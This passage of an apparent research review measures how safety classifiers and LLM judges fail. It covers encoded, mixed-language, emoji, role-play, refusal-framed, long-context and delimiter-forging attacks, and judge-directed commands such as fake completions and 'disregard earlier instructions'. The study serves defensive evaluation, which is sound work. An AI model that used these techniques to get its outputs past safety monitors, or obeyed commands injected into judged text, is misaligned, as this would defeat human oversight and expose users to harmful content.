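| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% |
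| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 8% |

In the Qwen and YuFeng families, larger models missed fewer altered requests, but they also missed fewer unaltered ones, so the improvement may not come from better decoding. From the smallest model to the largest, the increase in the miss rate due to the alterations fell from 19 to 11 percentage points in the YuFeng family, but was 7, 9 and 7 points in the Qwen family. In the Llama Guard 3 family, the larger model missed more requests of both kinds, and both models missed fewer altered requests than unaltered ones. Larger size therefore reduced the damage from altered text only in the YuFeng family. The team ran each model once, on test sets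 it had written and used while developing its own classifier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so that classifier's high rank deserves less weight than the comparisons within a family.

Altering a harmful request can thus make it easier to detect. The clearest case is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, which missed 38% of the unaltered harmful requests but only 16% of the altered ones. It also flagged 24% of altered harmless requests, compared with 7% in a larger set of unaltered ones. It seems to have treated strange text as a warning sign, which catches more attackers but can also flag harmless requests from people who type carelessly.

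The team also tested a small general model as a judge by prompting its own 0.6-billion-parameter model, before classifier training, to act as a guard. This judge missed 93% of harmful requests in the Russian test and 87% in an English benchmark with no deliberate alterations, while the trained classifier missed 11% and 21%. The two differed in prompt and scoring as well as training, but a general judge this small clearly fails even on unencoded text.

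### Classifiers outside their training languages

Guardrails differ widely in the languages they cover. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, lists ten guardrails by other developers. Six cover only English, three cover eight or nine languages, and Qwen3Guard-Gen covers 119.

The team tested these models against its own four classifiers on 63,431 requests in 133 languages, about threats to AI agents such as stolen credentials and malicious code. Its classifiers scored between 94.9% and 97.0% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the best rival scored 84.8%. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which covers 119 languages, caught 47.7% of the risky requests, while AgentDoG1.5-FG, which covers only English, caught 90.1%. Language coverage probably mattered less than the fact that Qwen3Guard-Gen's developers built it to detect harmful content rather than attacks on agents.

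A second test used 3,435 requests adapted and translated from other researchers' benchmarks. The team's largest classifier caught 97.6% of the risky requests with a precision of 85.8%, which implies that it also flagged about a third of the 1,120 harmless ones. Some of its success in many languages may therefore come from flagging requests readily.

Comparing versions of the same prompts gives a better measure of the effect of language. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents classifiers for 17 languages, makes this comparison for text that switches between languages. All the classifiers compared did worse on mixed text than on English. Aegis-Defensive, an existing classifier, had an F1 of about 81% on prompts that researchers had written as mixed-language attacks and 91% on the English versions. On a second dataset, it scored 83.9% in English, 80.4% in mixed languages and 75.2% in full translation.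 Full translation may have lowered its score more than mixing did because a mixed sentence still contains some English.

*Going PLACES* (2026) used prompts from people in the Global South who were trying to get harmful pictures from image generators. It ran two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API (a Google service that scores toxicity), on their mixed-language prompts and on versions in which Google Translate had put the non-English parts into English. The paper reports that 2.13% of all the prompts passed in mixed form but not in English. The share is higher among prompts flagged in English. If a filter flagged 20% of the prompts in English, about 11% of those would have passed in mixed form.

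An attacker can use such a gap only if the main model can follow the mixed request, as several small models can. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), switching from English to mixed-language requests raised the attack success rate from 74.8% to 84.1% for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 36.6% to 68.7% for a smaller Phi model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) cites a similar result by Yoo and colleagues, who combined up to ten languages in one prompt and reported 46.7% more successful attacks than in English.

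The same paper describes work by Shen and colleagues that distinguishes two ways an attack in another language can fail. The model may misunderstand the request and answer something irrelevant, or it may understand and give a harmless answer. In a language with little training data, a model may refuse less often but also misunderstand more, so a low refusal rate can make the attack look more dangerous than it is. Most of these studies also translate the whole request, so they can't show whether an attacker gains more from hiding the harmful part or the instruction around it.

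### Judge models

Al Masoud and colleagues report that inserting emojis into words reduced detection of unsafe text by an average of 12% across ten judges, though their summary table gives 12% as the maximum. They also report that ShieldLM's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5% under one jailbreak. The ten judges included trained classifiers such as Llama Guard as well as general models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so the average doesn't isolate the effect on the general models.

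In the emoji attack, the attacker gets around one of the usual limits on attacking an answer judge by asking the main model to put emojis into its own answer. Cheerful emojis made judges more likely to pass a text, and negative ones made them less likely to. The mood of the emoji would make no difference if the attack worked only by breaking tokens into unfamiliar fragments, so at least part of the effect is an influence failure.

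Most research on judges in other languages concerns ordinary translation, with no attacker. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges the same material in different languages and checked whether the verdicts matched. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and the multilingual model Aya Expanse on five tasks, including question answering, mathematics and summarising, that together covered 25 languages. Average agreement across languages was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Verdicts in European languages tended to match those in English more closely than verdicts in languages such as Arabic and Telugu did.

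A kappa of 0.3 makes the judges look more erratic than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would almost always return the same verdict, and kappa treats most of that agreement as chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If a judge marks a share q of the answers as correct, then Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)². On one question-answering dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo marked 97.7% as correct, which makes Pₑ about 0.954. Its kappa was 0.14, so P must have been about 0.96. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54 but marked only 65.6% as correct, and the same calculation gives a P of about 0.79. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts thus matched more often than GPT-4o's, despite its lower kappa.

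Fu and Liu also conclude that neither more parameters nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. This is some evidence against the idea that larger judges will have fewer problems with other languages, but it is indirect, since they tested judgments of correctness and relied on kappa.

Comparing judges with people avoids part of this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which the average kappa between people and a judge was 0.49 when the judge chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored a single answer. Agreement was especially low in Bengali under both methods. Safety guardrails usually assess one text at a time, as in the method with lower agreement.

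The disagreements between languages also don't appear to be just random variation. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that asking a judge several times in one language and taking a vote barely changed its performance. Voting across several languages was unreliable, and on two datasets it did substantially worse than a single verdict. The paper's own training method, however, improved both consistency and accuracy.

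These results describe ordinary weaknesses that affect anyone who writes in the language. An attacker can exploit them more fully by choosing the language in which the judge is weakest. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful texts in each of 20 languages and 40% in one more. Its average miss rate is under 7%, but an attacker who knows about the weak language can evade it 40% of the time, provided that the main model is competent in that language. Average scores across languages are therefore a poor measure of resistance to deliberate evasion, which has to be tested by searching for the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human annotator on English, Chinese and mixed answers, but English and Chinese are among the languages with the most training data, so it may still have such a weak spot in another language.

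There is even less evidence on how strong judges handle ciphers. Ahmed and colleagues tested small classifiers, Oblakov and colleagues tested trained guards and one tiny judge, and Fu and Liu used plain translations, so their results don't show how a frontier model judges encoded text. A frontier judge can probably read any common encoding if it can work through the text before answering. Many guardrails prevent this by asking for a yes or no as the first token. The judge then has to decode the text and apply the policy before writing anything, while the main model can decode the same request step by step as it answers. The judge could therefore fail to read a request that the main model can read, even if both are copies of the same model.

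## Tests of role-play, benign framing and long context

Role-play, benign framing and context overloading leave the harmful words readable, unlike encoding. In most of the experiments, researchers restyle stored answers or add text to them, then count how many harmful answers the judge stops flagging.

### Role-play

Role-play often gets chatbots to comply with harmful requests, but this is weak evidence that it would fool judges, because a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request and then refuse it, whereas a judge only has to report what it recognises. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of what happens inside models during role-play, suggests that refusal is the step that fails. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 2.5% of 520 harmful requests in plain form and 34.2% in role-play. On the requests where role-play turned a refusal into compliance, the model's score for recognising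 harm was still 0.741. A second score, measuring how far that recognition carried through to the start of the answer, was only 0.067, compared with 0.174 on requests that the model still refused.

If a model still recognizes a harmful request when it is framed as role-play, a judge could flag the request even when the role-play works on the chatbot that the judge protects. But the judge would also have to reflect that recognition in its verdict, and the paper tested only models that answer requests.

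Role-play can also appear in the answers a judge evaluates, because a chatbot playing a character may write its answer as a story. Eiras and colleagues tested this with 100 answers, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer in three styles, as a bullet list, a news report and a story, while keeping the information. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. In separate tests, they added benign text after the unchanged answers, or both before and after them.

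The table gives the false negative rates of the four safety classifiers tested. WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter guard model, and the HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter model that scores answers in a widely used jailbreak benchmark.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Rewritten as a story | Text added after | Text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
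| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |

Rewriting harmful answers as stories made three of the four classifiers miss more of them. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 answers (24 percentage points). News style doubled its miss rate to 24% but barely affected the others, and bullet lists changed no classifier's miss rate by more than two points. Rewriting changes the harmful passage, so a classifier may pass a story partly because the instructions have become vaguer, even if a person would still call it harmful. Adding text avoids this problem because it leaves the harmful passage unchanged.

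### Benign text around an answer

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four classifiers on unaltered answers. But when benign text followed the answers, it classified all 50 harmful and all 50 harmless ones as harmless, so its verdict no longer depended on the answer. The other classifiers followed no common pattern. Benign text on both sides of the answer impaired ShieldGemma much more than text after it alone, but did not impair the HarmBench classifier.

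The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the text after the answer to roughly 8,000 characters. The added text was an extended refusal with a lecture about safety, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of repeatedly telling the classifier that the answer is a refusal.

They also tested one general judge, Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model built to evaluate text under any rubric. It missed 6% of the harmful answers when they were unaltered, 34% when a very long refusal followed them and 42% when long refusals came before and after them. It did far better than WildGuard, although it had to write feedback before its verdict and the added texts were not all the same length.

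Gao used much shorter additions and compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models acting as judges. The test set contained 596 answers, each labelled by three people. Gao added a refusal before the answer, polite remarks around it, a statement of educational purpose, or an introduction presenting it as fiction. The last five columns show flip rates, and the "any" column counts an answer if at least one of the four framings flipped its verdict.

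| Judge | Recall before framing | Refusal | Polite remarks | Educational purpose | Fiction | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 38.9% | 18.3% | 31.4% | 41.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 83.0% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 100% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, a refusal alone flipped as many verdicts as all four framings together, so every verdict that another framing flipped also flipped after a refusal. For Phi-3.5-mini, fiction worked slightly better than a refusal, and the four framings together flipped many more verdicts than any one alone.

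Two annotators checked a random sample of 80 flipped answers to see whether they were still harmful. They agreed on 75, and after discussion they counted all 80 as harmful. In two of the five disagreements, the refusal at the start of the answer had misled one annotator, so people can make this mistake too.

Flip rates alone exaggerate the difference between some of these judges, because a judge can only lose detections that it had. The recall left after framing is:

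remaining recall = recall × (1 − flip rate)

For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 0.974 × 0.966, or about 94%. For Phi-3.5-mini it gives 0.648 × 0.429, or 28%, for Qwen2.5-7B it gives 0.174 × 0.170, or 3%, and for Qwen2.5-3B it gives 0%. Gao's figures imply about 270 harmful answers in the test set, of which the four judges would still catch about 254, 75, 8 and 0.

Phi-3.5-mini has a lower flip rate than Qwen2.5-7B, but it loses more detections under framing, about 100 compared with 39 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's main problem is that it misses 83% of harmful answers even without an attack. An operator who looked only at flip rates would try to make it more resistant to framing, but its rubric or threshold needs attention first.

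The calculation assumes that framing never helps a judge catch an answer it had missed, and that the attacker can try all four framings on each answer and keep whichever works. If the attacker used a single refusal and made no second attempt, Phi-3.5-mini would still catch about 40% of harmful answers.

The classifier's high recall came with more false alarms. Judging from its precision of 83.5%, it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, compared with about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. This gap could explain part of the difference in robustness. A judge that rarely flags anything may have many of its correct verdicts just above the threshold, where a small change to the text can reverse them. But Phi-3.5-mini flagged about 13% of harmless answers and was still easy to mislead, so a low flagging rate can't be the whole explanation.

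The test favoured the classifier in other ways. The 596 answers come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate the classifier, which was also larger than any of the general judges. Those judges had to answer in one word under a single rubric that Gao had not tuned. All four models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on one graphics card. The compressed classifier reproduced 98.7% of its published verdicts, but there was no similar check for the judges.

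The flip rates for the two Qwen models are based on only 47 and 16 answers. A result of 39 flips in 47 is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 91%, and 16 flips in 16 with a rate as low as 79%. Even the low ends are far above the classifier's 3.4%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. It is less clear whether the difference would persist with better judges or a better rubric. Also, the paper is a preprint by a single author, so its results need independent replication.

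### Whether special training explains robustness

Gao recommends a classifier over a general judge for scoring answers, but warns that an attacker with the weights of an open classifier can still defeat it. Eiras and colleagues also conclude that their results justify safety-specific judges. But WildGuard is a safety-specific model, and a refusal added after the answer defeated it completely. A one-sentence refusal did not defeat the HarmBench classifier, but one of about 8,000 characters did.

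What a model was trained on probably matters more than whether it had safety training. Eiras and colleagues attribute the HarmBench classifier's relative robustness to its developers having tested it under several altered conditions. A trained classifier can be excellent on familiar forms of text and poor on others. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. Some of that gap may exist because the public prompts were in its training data, in which case the higher score overstates its ability.

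Newer guards also differ in how often framing changes their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues applied six framings to 300 harmful answers and three to 300 refusals, then gave the framed texts to eight judges. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts on harmful answers when a claim about a university course came first, and 8.3% when a refusal came first. None of the nine framings changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's correct verdicts, below its noise floor of 1.5%. Both are trained guards, but gpt-oss-safeguard reasoned before its verdict and received a written policy, while Llama Guard 4 returned a label directly. Either of these differences, or the training data, could explain the result.

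### General judges in 2026

The general judges in the same study were flipped much less often than Gao's. The refusal that flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under the generic rubric flipped only 0.7% for Qwen-Plus and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Gao's judges had flip rates of 39% to 88% under a similar framing. The newer judges are more capable and had a more explicit rubric, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

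GPT-4o-mini's generic rubric already stated that an answer may begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, but the judge still misjudged such answers. A shorter rubric with a narrower question about usable harmful content reduced the judge's flip rate to 1.7%. A warning against a specific trick may therefore help less than a simpler question, but Zhou and colleagues compared only two rubrics on one model, so the rubric's effect is hard to assess.

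GPT-4o-mini kept most of its detections even when the framing reversed 19.9% of them. It flagged 291 of the 300 harmful answers (97%) before the refusal was added and 235 (78%) after, including two it had previously missed. Llama Guard 4 went from 277 to 244 under the university framing. These rates are well above Phi-3.5-mini's 40% after a single refusal, but an attacker who can make several attempts would still find many answers that pass.

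Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because the errors mostly repeat rather than occurring at random. Zhou and colleagues scored the framed answers three times and found that 14.4% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts flipped every time. For Llama Guard 4, the figure was 11.9%, almost the same as its single-run rate.

Framing flipped more correct verdicts when it gave the judge a reason to treat the answer as an exception. Framings that added a claim, such as a refusal or an official purpose, flipped an average of 6.2% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4. Commentary without a new claim, such as a disclaimer or moral reflection, flipped an average of 2.1% and 1.7%, respectively.

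Some commentary improved detection. When a disclaimer was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful answers it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. When a moral warning was added at the end, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 answers it had previously missed, and it also kept all its earlier flags. Chatbots often attach disclaimers to harmful answers, so these models may have learned to treat a disclaimer as a sign of harm.

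The results also varied with the subject of the answer. Under the refusal, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 46% for disinformation, but none of its 17 correct verdicts on malware and hacking flipped. Under the university framing, Llama Guard 4 was also weak on disinformation but made no new errors on hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. If so, a robustness test made up mostly of hacking requests would overstate how safe a judge is.

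These framings can appear in an answer that nobody has edited. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examined 933 unsafe answers that chatbots gave to adversarial requests. The most common pattern was to present harmful instructions as history or education, and another frequent one was a refusal followed by the forbidden information. Such framing therefore occurs in ordinary jailbreak tests, where nobody is trying to deceive the judge, and judges' errors on it already affect the reported results.

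### Larger and frontier judges

If the theoretical argument about influence failures is right, they will not necessarily become rarer as judges get larger. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) provide a partial test in *Safer or Luckier?*, which covers 11 general judges, including larger and smaller models from five families. They paired each answer with a copy that had an apology added at the start, and asked the judges which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, because the apology removed nothing from the answer.

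The table gives the net preference for the copy with the apology. Zero means no preference overall, and a negative figure means the judge preferred the original more often.

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 66% | 48% |
| Claude 3 | 46% | 67% |
| Mistral | 39% | 40% |
| Command R | −2% | −49% |

The larger model was more biased in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, less biased in the Claude 3 and Command R families, and about the same in the Mistral family. That fits the prediction. The test probably overstates the practical problem, because the judge had almost nothing but the apology to base a preference on. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models, an apology moved the overall win rate by at most 15 percentage points. All these judges are now old, and none was deciding whether a single text crossed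 a safety threshold.

Evidence on frontier judges is indirect. Zhou and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, to limit costs. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, requests containing recent slang or unfamiliar events, with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. Correct explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06 on a set of 194 English requests, while explanations taken from other requests caused no notable drop.

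This shows that the judges could ignore irrelevant text, but the text was short and contained no excuses. Alloula and colleagues also found that judges seldom changed their verdicts when a new safety policy contradicted what they had learned in training. This rigidity could make a judge less likely to accept a false claim of educational purpose, but it would also make the judge worse at applying a policy that permits educational content.

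A newer model seems less rigid. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship OpenAI model, on 200 items. Equivalent rewordings of the rubric changed no more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did, but replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59% of verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. The test varied only the rubric, not the text being judged, so it can't show whether framing would work. Because 6.3% of the model's verdicts varied between identical runs, a framing test would need enough texts to separate a small effect from that noise.

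### Long context

A judge can also fail on long text that contains no excuse for the harm. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, inserted harmful and harmless requests and answers into Wikipedia passages. They tested 15 configurations of 12 guardrails on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless texts passed fell by only about one point. The table gives detection rates for five of the guardrails.

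| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict setting | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |

With neutral text, WildGuard still caught 76% of harmful material at 1,024 words. In the earlier test, Eiras and colleagues added only a few hundred words and it caught none. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain that failure, and the content of the added refusal was probably the main cause.

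A guardrail could miss harmful content in longer texts because it handles long input badly, or because the harmful part makes up a smaller share of the text. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also built long texts by repeating the harmful part until it filled the required length. Average detection fell from 85% to 68% with these texts, and from 76% to 25% when neutral text filled the space. Most of the loss with neutral text therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part from length itself.

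Dilution affects attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to what a model computes next. For the token at which the guardrail decides, the paper compares the total attention on the harmful part, A_h, with the total on the filler, A_f. Their ratio follows from the definition of σ, the attention on an average harmful token divided by the attention on an average filler token:

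A_h / A_f = σ × n_h / n_f

Here n_h and n_f are the numbers of harmful and filler tokens. If σ is 20 and the harmful part has 100 tokens, that part receives ten times as much attention as 200 filler tokens. It receives only a tenth as much as 20,000 filler tokens, even though the guardrail still weights each harmful token 20 times as heavily as a filler token.

In the six guardrails whose internals Chen and colleagues examined, attention on the harmful part of the text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. The gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. Neither decline appeared when the text consisted only of repeated harmful material.

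The researchers then hid everything except the harmful part from the guardrails' attention in texts of at least 8,192 words, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails still flagged 24.0% of the texts, even though no harmful words were visible. Some of the apparently correct flags on long texts may therefore be false alarms that happened to match the label.

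At 16,384 words, guardrails caught harmful requests about 31 percentage points more often at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle. They detected harmful answers most easily at the beginning. Replacing the Wikipedia text with real conversations, program code or Chinese text reduced the average loss, but it was still 33 to 41 points.

### Short documents and prompted judges

Some guardrails change their verdicts after much smaller additions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined systems that retrieve documents to help a chatbot answer. The study added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful requests and tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models prompted as judges, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong.

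Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of the changes were for the worse, so benign documents caused it to newly miss roughly 22% of all the harmful requests. Both general models were more stable than the Llama Guards on requests. On answers, however, gpt-oss-20B was the least stable of the five, changing 15% of its verdicts. gpt-oss-120B did better than gpt-oss-20B on both tasks.

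The first document caused most of the changes, and adding more, up to ten, made little difference for most models. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. This may be consistent with the results from longer texts, because ten documents are still short compared with 32,768 words. Some guardrails in the longer test also changed little up to about 4,000 words and then declined sharply. Llama Guard 4 was again an exception, as its detection had already fallen by more than half at 1,024 words, and it was the model most sensitive to the number of documents.

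*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well general models find toxic and hateful material in long prompts. The models had the best balance of precision and recall when about a quarter of the text was harmful. They did worse when very little of it was harmful, which dilution can explain, but also when nearly all of it was, which dilution can't.

Chen and colleagues also tested 960 prompts based on a published jailbreak that places a harmful request inside long, harmless text written by a language model. The six guardrails caught 65% of these prompts on average, and individual guardrails caught between 35% and 93%. The researchers did not run the prompts on a chatbot in the same experiment, so the 35% missed on average is only an upper limit on the share of attacks that would have succeeded.

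Long input can also stop a guardrail from giving a usable verdict. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs did not follow its required format. Chen and colleagues treated such outputs as errors, so an unreadable verdict on a harmful text counted as a miss. An operator could block any text with an unreadable verdict, which would catch some of these attacks but would also block long, harmless documents.

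## Tests of delimiters, embedded instructions and combined techniques

Benign framing and long filler can mislead trained classifiers as well as judge models. Embedded instructions, which are passages in the judged text that address the judge, are mainly a problem for judges. A classifier that only outputs a label can't follow a command in the text, though the command may happen to change its score. A judge can follow the command because it receives its rubric and the judged text as one sequence of tokens and, as *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, has to infer which parts have authority.

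An attacker can manipulate an LLM judge through the text it evaluates in several ways. The text can imitate the delimiter that marks the end of the material, so that whatever follows looks like part of the rubric. It can contain a command. It can imitate the judge's own output, such as a line of reasoning or a finished verdict, which the model may then continue. It can also contain a false claim, such as that somebody has already checked the answer.

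Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, distinguishes instructive attacks, which inject a command, from content attacks, which manipulate the content to shift the verdict. A perfect boundary between the rubric and the material being judged would stop injected commands but not false claims in the material.

### What delimiters do

Developers usually mark off the judged text with quotation marks, tags or headings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such delimiters useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary, because no software stops the model from following a command inside them.

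Software does not enforce the separation a delimiter marks, so a delimiter works only as well as the model has learned to use it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that the choice of character used to separate worked examples in a prompt affected models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Telling the model which separator the prompt used improved performance by 1.5% to 27.9%. Fine-tuning on randomly varied separators did not make models less sensitive to the choice.

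An attacker can defeat a delimiter by forging it, or by writing a command that the model obeys even inside the delimiters. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) deals with forgery by making delimiters from reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot produce. It also trains the model to treat the text between them as material to read rather than obey. *LTBD* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains only the numerical representations of four delimiters, which surround the trusted instruction and the untrusted data. Both methods rely on training to make the model respect the boundary, so a command in an unfamiliar form might get through, as with other kinds of safety training.

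### RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, the broadest test of such attacks on judges, with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Its eight tasks are translation, summarising, three coding tasks, logic, mathematics and factual recall. For each item, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people checked that it was poor. The attack then altered this answer. In pointwise tests, the judge scored the altered answer, typically from 1 to 10. In pairwise tests, the judge chose between the altered answer and a good reference answer, once in each order.

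Eight of the attacks need no feedback from the judge. They include a bare command, a command to disregard earlier instructions, a fake completion (text suggesting the judge's task is already finished), fake reasoning in favour of the answer, and a combination of such techniques. The other seven search for effective wording. On translation, the combined attack ranked first on every measure against each of four judges, so it also transferred best. It succeeded in 94.55% of pointwise tests and 51.06% of pairwise tests.

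The pointwise figure depends on a generous definition of success. For each answer, Li and colleagues calculate a gain that allows for any change in the answer's real quality:

gain = 0.1 × (s₁ − s₀) − (q₁ − q₀)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and q₀ and q₁ are quality scores between 0 and 1 from a separate automatic measure. The attack succeeds if the gain is above zero, so raising a poor translation's score from 2 to 3 is enough. An attack can succeed even if the judge's score stays at 2, because if the inserted text lowers the quality measure from 0.40 to 0.35, the gain is 0.05. Irrelevant text could easily lower a translation's measured quality like this, so the 94.55% probably overstates how often the judge's score rose.

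Some of the 51.06% pairwise figure may be ordinary error, because it counts every failure to choose the reference answer, including failures that would have happened without an attack. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is wrong in one of the two orders, which gives a "success rate" of 50% with no attack.

Success varied widely by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the success rate in pairwise comparisons was 74.0% for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. Li and colleagues suggest that judges are easier to manipulate when the criteria are partly subjective. Success also varied by judge, ranging in mathematics from 6.8% against Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% against Mistral-7B.

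The judge prompt could matter just as much. Against Mistral-7B, a fake-completion attack succeeded 37.5% of the time with a very simple judge prompt and 96.25% of the time with Arena-Hard, a detailed prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the same attack never succeeded with Arena-Hard but succeeded 73.33% of the time with a prompt from Google Vertex. No single prompt was safest for every model, and adding delimiters did not reduce attack success.

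### Scores and comparisons

Al Masoud and colleagues describe earlier work by Raina and colleagues, who found that absolute scoring is much easier to manipulate than comparison. A four-word phrase, found using a small model, made larger judges give top scores to any text that contained it. Comparisons were harder to manipulate because the attacked answer can appear in either position, so the same phrase has to push the judge towards the first answer in one order and the second in the other.

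Li and colleagues also found fewer failures in comparisons than in scoring, although changing a judge's choice is a stricter test of an attack than slightly raising a score. When they gave one judge more than two candidates, the attacked answer won less often, with the sharpest drop between two and three. Some of that drop would occur even if the judge chose at random, because the attacked answer's chance of winning would fall from one half to one third.

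Most guardrails assess one text at a time, so comparison can't protect them.

### From quality judges to safety judges

RobustJudge tests whether attacks can make a poor answer look good, whereas an attack on a safety judge has to move a harmful answer across a threshold. If the judge scores harmlessness from 1 to 10 and passes scores of 6 or more, a harmful answer that scores 2 needs to gain at least four points.

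The average gains that Li and colleagues report show how much this requirement matters. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, had a pointwise attack success rate of 82.82% across seven attacks, but its average gain was only 0.118, or 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. Most such shifts would probably not reach the threshold. gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, had a success rate of 92.10% and an average gain of 0.256. Under the instruction to disregard earlier instructions, its average gain was 0.86, or 8.6 points, which would take almost any answer over the threshold. The model may not follow that instruction as readily under a safety rubric, but a judge that does follow it can fail completely.

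In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) count an attack as successful if it moves a score by at least two points or reverses a comparison. By that measure, their combination of techniques succeeded in 41.2% of attacks on GPT-4 and 38.5% of attacks on Claude 3 Opus. They report changed verdicts in only 22.7% and 20.3% of attacks, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test on safety judges, putting a fake block of reasoning before harmful answers. The block reversed 2.4% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.8% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.4% for any other language model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful answers that it had previously missed, and still flagged all those it had caught before. Fake reasoning had a far stronger effect on RobustJudge's quality judges. However, the safety judges may have faced an easier test, because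 the block imitated the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer rather than the judge's, and did not ask for a verdict.

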